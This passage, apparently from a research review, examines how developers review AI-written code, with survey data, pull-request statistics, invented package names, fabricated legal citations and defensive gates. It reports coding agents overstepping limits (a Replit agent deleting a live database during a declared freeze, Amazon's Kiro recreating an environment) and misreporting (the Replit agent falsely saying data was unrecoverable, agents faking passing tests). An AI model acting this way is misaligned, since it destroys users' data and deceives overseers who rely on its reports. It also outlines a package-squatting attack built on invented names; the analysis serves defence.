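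An experiment could test more directly whether programmers check an agent's code less closely when they requested it themselves. Two programmers would each give the same agent the same task, then review both results. If each found more faults in the other's version, the cause would probably be a difference in scrutiny. Researchers would also need to record how often the programmers rejected sound code, since they might simply be harsher on other people's work.

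### Volume, pressure and unclear ownership

Many developers say they have too much code to check. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 77.8% said the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common in their projects. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code.

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts from the discussion websites Reddit and Hacker News. One contributor described a team of six reviewers who received 30 pull requests a day. If each pull request took half an hour to review, each reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day reviewing. Some developers wrote that their teams had responded by refusing pull requests of more than 500 lines, or by requiring authors to review their own code before anyone else did.

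*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, which draws its theory from blog posts and Reddit discussions, proposes that having too much code to review makes reviewers worse at finding errors over time. Overloaded reviewers read less closely because they have less time and the work becomes tedious. They then learn less about the code, which makes errors harder to recognise in later reviews. In the earlier formula, d, the chance that a check finds an error, was fixed. If this theory is right, skipping a check today lowers d later, so a check can be worth more than the errors it finds that day.

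Competing demands may matter as well as volume. In Wu and colleagues' survey, people who found it mentally demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to approve code they did not fully understand, as were people who found approval requests and other interruptions demanding. These correlations were weak (about .2), but they fit the older finding that people monitor machines less closely when several tasks compete for their attention. The correlations could also arise because approving code without fully understanding it makes later supervision harder.

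In some of the posts that Baltes and colleagues analysed, developers also complain that employers require teams to use AI tools. One of Wu and colleagues' respondents wrote that AI added more work than it saved, but that "we are very pressured to use it". If a manager rewards fast delivery and gives no credit for careful review, it is sensible for employees to check less than the company as a whole would want.

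Ownership is also a problem. A reviewer can usually ask the person who wrote a change why it works as it does, but someone who submits AI-written code may not know. In one post, a reviewer asked colleagues whether they knew what their code did, and refused the change when they did not. Another reviewer complained of being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". That suspicion could make a reviewer read more closely, but if it is right, the team has lost the check of the submitter reading the code first. Some organisations try to restore that check by making whoever submits a pull request responsible for all of it, including anything an AI wrote.

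Online discussions are better evidence of what people complain about than of how common the problems are. Baltes and colleagues searched for the phrase "AI slop", a contemptuous term for low-quality AI output, and excluded one discussion because it was about using AI successfully. *3100 Opinions* covers a wider range of views, but companies that sell review tools wrote some of its sources, and chatbots may have written others. Its theory of how volume affects review therefore still needs testing.

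### What developers say and what they do

Programmers know that they are supposed to check their work, so they probably overstate how often they do it. In an earlier experiment on medical questions, people reported reading the sources for about twice as many answers as their clicks showed. Sonar's survey figure of 48% who always check generated code may therefore be too high. Admissions of not checking are more believable because they don't make developers look better. One example is admitting to approving an agent's request to read a password file without examining the request. Developers may also mean different things by "close review".

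Some survey answers may not come from developers. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They excluded 251 because people finished the questionnaire too quickly, and all of these came from the openly advertised part of the survey. Another excluded submission contained an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", which looks like text copied from a chatbot. *Plausible Is Not Enough* used no such attention checks, but it also paid nothing, so people had less reason to submit false answers.

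In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared what developers say with what they do. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and AI. They then watched 14 of the engineers do a programming task with an agent that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. The engineers could choose to add a feature, start a new project or fix a bug, and the instructions did not mention security.

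In the interviews, most of the 14 engineers said they did not fully trust AI with security, and most rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. Several compared the AI to a junior colleague whose work needs checking. But none of them mentioned security in their first prompt, even though they had just discussed it. Only two noticed a security problem that the task had not pointed out.

One of the two engineers had asked for code that lets users update their profiles. The AI's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could have changed another person's profile by sending that person's ID number. She saw at once that the code needed to check who was logged in. The other engineer asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, without having a particular flaw in mind, and learned of a way to overload the system that he had not considered.

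One of these two applied specific knowledge, and the other had a habit of asking. Years of experience and familiarity with AI tools did not distinguish them from the other twelve. Bappy and colleagues argue that AI tools encourage people to describe what a program should do and leave security for later, when deadlines limit the time for it. One engineer said, "I become lazy with AI tools", and explained that he no longer read the code line by line.

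With only 14 people, the study cannot show how common this is among engineers in general, and a newer model might have added the missing protections without being asked. The engineers also knew that nobody would use the code. One was satisfied with what the AI had produced but said he would not accept it in his actual job. He may well be more careful there, but the only evidence is his own statement.

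## Code review records and cases of unchecked output

GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code, records who opened each pull request, who commented on it and who merged it. These records don't depend on what developers say about their own habits. But a reviewer who reads a change closely and then approves it without comment leaves the same record as one who approves it without reading it.

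### Pull requests merged without review

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, counted the merged pull requests in popular open-source projects that had no review or comment from anyone other than their creator and AI tools.

| Who opened the merged pull request | No feedback from another person |
|---|---|
| A person, with no sign of an agent | 19.8% |
| A person working with an agent | 79.0% |
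| An agent, from its own account | 1.7% |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks. A programmer who asks an agent for a change and comments on the result counts as another person if the agent opened the pull request, but as its creator if she opened it herself. The records also don't show whether she read the code before opening it.

The contrast was sharpest among people who had no earlier code in the project. When they worked with an agent, 87% of their merged pull requests had no outside feedback, compared with 23% when they did not. Projects merged the agent-assisted pull requests after about four hours on average and the others after 3.7 days. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may give agents the easy tasks. Some of these newcomers may also have been insiders. The study classified everyone by their status on the date of the project's first AI-assisted pull request, so a developer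 hired a week later counts as an outsider even if she has permission to merge her own work.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests from the same collection. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only 15.9%. But in the projects where the researchers could also examine human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. In the remaining projects, people took part in reviewing only about 10% of agent-written pull requests, but those projects may give little review to anyone's code.

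The two studies also differ widely on how often people review human-written code. Gao found feedback from another person on about 80% of merged human-written pull requests, while Duma found human participation in less than a third of human-written pull requests. This may be partly because Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved it. A statement that "61% of agents' pull requests get no review" therefore means little without a figure for human-written code measured the same way.

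More recent records show a smaller difference in whether people review AI code, and a larger change in how much they write about any code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI, up to June 2026. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no sign of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so it came mainly from the most prolific people. For 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, the rate fell below 30%. Only 17% of pull requests showed signs of AI, so the group without them probably also contained a good deal of AI-written code.

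Reviewers' comments per line of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026, to 46% of the earlier rate for code without signs of AI and 36% for code with them. Over the same period, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. Multiplying these figures suggests that each contributor's work was receiving about as many comments as before, or slightly more, spread over almost three times as much code.

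People who build language models presumably know the models' limits well, but Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### What reviewers discuss

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, each about a particular block of changed code. People reviewed an agent's code in only 6,519 of them. These conversations were 11.8% longer than those where people reviewed human-written code, averaging about 1.97 comments instead of 1.76.

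Longer conversations don't necessarily mean closer scrutiny, because many of the comments came from agents. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked for part of a change to go into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, but the reviewer later learned that it had no way to.

Among review conversations that ended after a person's opening comments, about half led to a related code change, for both agent code and human code. Across all conversations, the opening comments led directly to a change in 17.5% of those about agent code and 47.6% of those about human code. This gap doesn't by itself show that projects ignore reviews of agent code, because two-thirds of the conversations about agent code continued past the opening comments, while almost none of those about human code did.

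Reviewers asked questions to understand the code in 17% of conversations about agent code, compared with 31% for human code. They were also more likely to propose a change to agent code without asking anything or naming a weakness (33% compared with 12%). Duma and colleagues likewise found that 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Reviews may therefore uncover fewer missing requirements, since an author may remember one while answering a question.

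Zhong and colleagues' data leave out pull requests that nobody commented on, so it is quite possible that people review agent code less often but discuss it at greater length when they do.

### Rules about disclosing AI use

Many projects want contributors to disclose their use of AI, partly so that reviewers know when they are reviewing AI-assisted work. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found a disclosure requirement in 60 of 118 project policies on AI, and *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) later found one in 48.8% of the policies it covered. Some policies require disclosure only if AI wrote a "significant" part of a contribution, and let contributors decide what is significant.

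A 2026 study by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich linked such policies to more disclosure and to "more extensive review interactions", according to *Plausible Is Not Enough*. This link does not show that disclosure makes reviews longer or better. A project may adopt a policy because it has begun to receive many poor contributions, which would have needed more discussion anyway. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, telling reviewers that an AI had written a revision had no detectable effect on their decisions.

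### Twice the pull requests, but no more reverts

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer opened 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. About 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

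| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, so these shares imply that about nine times as many pull requests had no human review. The number of people reviewing grew by only half. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but gave twice as many approvals without comment. As in the open-source projects, people seem to have had a roughly fixed amount of attention to give.

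He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-labelled pull requests were about as likely as others to receive human review, but they received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. Reviewers may therefore have been slightly more careful with code they knew came from an AI, even though the share of all code that anyone commented on fell by almost half.

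A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it caused trouble. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests after AI use spread, even though there was less human review. The simplest explanation is that the code was sound. It may instead have contained more errors, but tests and AI reviewers caught them before merging, or they reached production and nobody has found them yet.

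The third explanation is easy to underestimate because the revert rate can stay the same while hidden errors increase. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 merged changes contain a serious error, and engineers have time to find 20 of these, fixing ten with a new change and reverting the other ten. The revert rate is 1%, and 30 errors remain hidden. If review gets worse and 75 of every 1,000 merged changes contain a serious error, but engineers still find only 20 and revert ten, the revert rate stays at 1% while the number of hidden errors rises to 55.

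Engineers may also now be more likely to fix a faulty change than revert it, since AI makes fixes easier. With AI use at its April 2026 level, the estimated number of bug fixes per developer was 2.6 times as high as without AI, while pull requests of all kinds were 1.8 times as high. The researchers could not tell whether the additional fixes corrected old errors or new ones. They found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. That makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but two weeks is too short to reveal a security flaw that an attacker might find a year later.

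To distinguish these explanations, the company could trace each serious error to the change that introduced it and record which people and tools had reviewed that change. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for such retrospectives.

### Packages that don't exist

Most programs rely on packages, which are ready-made software that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI, the registry for Python. Anyone can publish a package under any unused name. A language model can invent a package name, much as it can invent a reference.

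Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 pieces of code in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024). On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for openly available models. When the researchers repeated some of the prompts ten times, 43% of the invented package names appeared all ten times.

This repetition makes an attack possible. An attacker can ask a popular model common programming questions, note which invented package names recur, and publish a harmful package under one of them. Later, a programmer asks for help with a similar task, receives code that uses the same name, and installs the package. If it also does roughly what its name suggests, her program works, and she has no obvious reason to suspect that the package is copying her passwords.

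Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, tested part of this attack. Models kept recommending a Python package called "huggingface-cli", which did not exist, so Lanyado published an empty package under that name. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and the Chinese company Alibaba told users of one of its projects to install it.

Before Lanyado registered the name, a search of the registry would have shown within seconds that the package did not exist, and the installation command would have failed. After registration, the same search would have found the package and might have reassured people. To find the error, they would have needed to check who had published the package and when, or look up the installation instructions for the real Hugging Face tool, which gave a different package name. In the cost formula, registering the name sharply lowers d, the chance that a simple lookup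 finds the error.

Experience may also lead programmers to underestimate the risk of invented packages. A package that nobody has registered causes an error message and wastes a minute, so someone who has met several may regard them as just a nuisance, even though the dangerous ones, which someone has registered, cause no error message.

The rates in the 2024 study are a poor guide to current tools, because its models are now obsolete and agents that search a registry before recommending a package should invent fewer names. But even a much lower rate could leave attackers with opportunities. A model that invented one package name in every 2,000 recommendations would still invent 500 in a million, and an attacker needs only one that recurs.

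### Court filings after Mata v. Avianca

In 2023, lawyers for the plaintiff in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, submitted a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. He told the court he had not realised ChatGPT could make up cases, so ignorance of its limits may explain the mistake.

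That explanation became less plausible as the case grew famous, but similar filings continued. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It contained more than 500 decisions by the end of 2025. Many involved people who represented themselves and may never have heard of *Mata*, but others involved lawyers.

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case, a lawyer who knew about the risk used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions and did not check them. He also knew that his firm restricted the use of such tools. Two colleagues whose names were also on the motions did not catch the invented citations. In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco removed all three from the case, reasoning that fines and public embarrassment had not been enough to deter lawyers.

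A lawyer can look up a citation in a legal database within a minute or two, so these filings don't fit well with the view that people skip checks because checking takes too much effort. The opposing side also has good reason to look it up. But a lawyer in a hurry may have thought the motion was very unlikely to contain an invented citation, or assumed that a colleague would check it. Either belief would make the check seem less worthwhile than it was.

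Such cases prove that people can know about an error and still let it through, but they don't show how often this happens. The database includes only filings in which someone noticed the problem and a court addressed it. Nobody has counted the filings in which a lawyer used a chatbot and then removed an invented case. If many more lawyers are using chatbots, the number of sanctions could rise even if the average user becomes more careful.

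### Failures in production

First-hand accounts of software failures have the same limitation, but they give more detail about which checks were missing. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, posted daily reports on building an application with an agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then reported that nobody could restore the database, but Lemkin was able to do so.

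Lemkin gave the instruction because he expected that the agent might do something unwanted. But the agent still had access to the live database, so only its compliance protected the data. Replit's chief executive responded by announcing that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* draws the same lesson from a database incident in which the backup was exposed to the same failure as the original. It notes that a warning in a prompt does not limit what an agent is able to do.

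In December 2025, an Amazon service for tracking customers' cloud spending went down in one region of China after engineers let the company's agent, Kiro, make changes. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours and that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied publicly that the cause was human error, because an engineer had broader permissions than intended, and that any other tool could have caused the same outage. Both accounts may be true. Amazon also began requiring peer review for access to production.

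Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, announced that he had written none of its code himself. Within days, Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its database, which held about 1.5 million access keys and 35,000 email addresses. The code lacked a standard setting that limits which records each user can see. As with the connection that trusted every certificate, ordinary use of the site would not have revealed the fault, but trying to read the database as an outsider would have. It is not publicly known whether anyone reviewed the code before launch.

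Programmers deleted databases and left them open to strangers long before coding agents existed, so three incidents cannot show that agents have made such failures more common.

### Checks that don't rely on vigilance

Replit's response to the deleted database would protect a user who was tired, hurried or too trusting. A software team can also set up checks that run every time, whatever anyone believes about AI, but it matters whether those checks can stop a change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, which may record an objection while the change goes ahead, from a gate, which blocks the change.

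Required tests, the most familiar gate, are valuable because an agent's report that it has finished is poor evidence that its code works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes one set of trials in which a model submitted work every time, but only 44% of the submissions passed an independent check.

Code that passes its tests can still contain errors. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined published results for 14,446 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. A stricter set of tests rejected 18.6% of them. Some of these rejections may be unfair, because the stricter tests sometimes demand behaviour that the original request did not mention. Tests that the agent writes itself may be too lenient, as in the account-deletion example. Agents have also sometimes faked passing results. A team can reduce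 both problems by having a person choose the difficult test cases and preventing the agent from editing those tests.

Static analysis means examining code without running it, usually by searching for patterns known to be dangerous. CodeQL, a widely used tool, has a rule that detects Java programs that accept every certificate, and it applies the rule the same way to every file. But it has no rule for a company's discount policy, and people can ignore its warnings. Some of the researchers who studied the company with the doubled output had earlier found that the number of static analysis warnings rose and stayed high in open-source projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor. This suggests that a tool that only warns will leave many problems in place.

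A company can automate dependency checks by configuring its computers to install only packages on an approved list, or to refuse any package published in the past few weeks. Either rule would stop a programmer from installing a package that an attacker registered yesterday, even if she didn't know that chatbots invent package names. The argument for these rules is based on how the attack works, not on trials. A waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, and an attacker can publish a package and wait until the period ends. An approved list depends on the judgment of the person who approves new entries.

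A compulsory second reviewer may know things that the author and the agent don't. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues in which greater participation in code review was associated with fewer defects after release. That was a correlation in human-written software, and careful teams may both review more and release fewer defects. But a second review still depends on vigilance. At the company with the doubled output, humans approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and requiring two approvals could produce more approvals without comment.

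Reviewers may check more carefully if they are answerable for what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an independent examiner without help from AI. If they can't, its release has to wait. The audits would test whether someone understood the code, which an approval record can't show. Nobody has yet tried them at an AI company, and they would take time away from reviewing.

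Shen and colleagues judged 55 of 90 patches to be wrong, although all 90 had passed the usual tests. They had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review the patches. Opus, the largest model, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected about 9% of the correct patches. Opus's reviews cost about nine cents each on average.

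In this part of the benchmark, the stricter tests rejected about 17% of the patches that had passed the usual ones. If an AI reviewer accepted 45% of wrong patches and 91% of correct ones, about 9% of the patches it accepted would be wrong. By the cost formula, such a review is an excellent check for nine cents, but it would still miss almost half of the errors.

The true performance could be better or worse than the results suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the request may not have required the behaviour that the patch got wrong, so accepting them may have been reasonable. All the patches came from one project, Django. Two of the three authors, including the first, work for a company whose product uses an AI reviewer as a gate, although the results do not make a strong case for using one.

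People may also disregard what AI reviewers write. In Zhong and colleagues' data, projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested. More than 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended without a reply. Some of the suggestions were probably wrong or trivial, and adoption rates don't show how many good ones people missed. Requiring the AI reviewer's approval before code is merged would force people to respond to its objections, but wouldn't catch the errors it accepts. The company whose output doubled had begun merging some pull requests on automated approval alone, so such errors could reach production without anyone having read the code.
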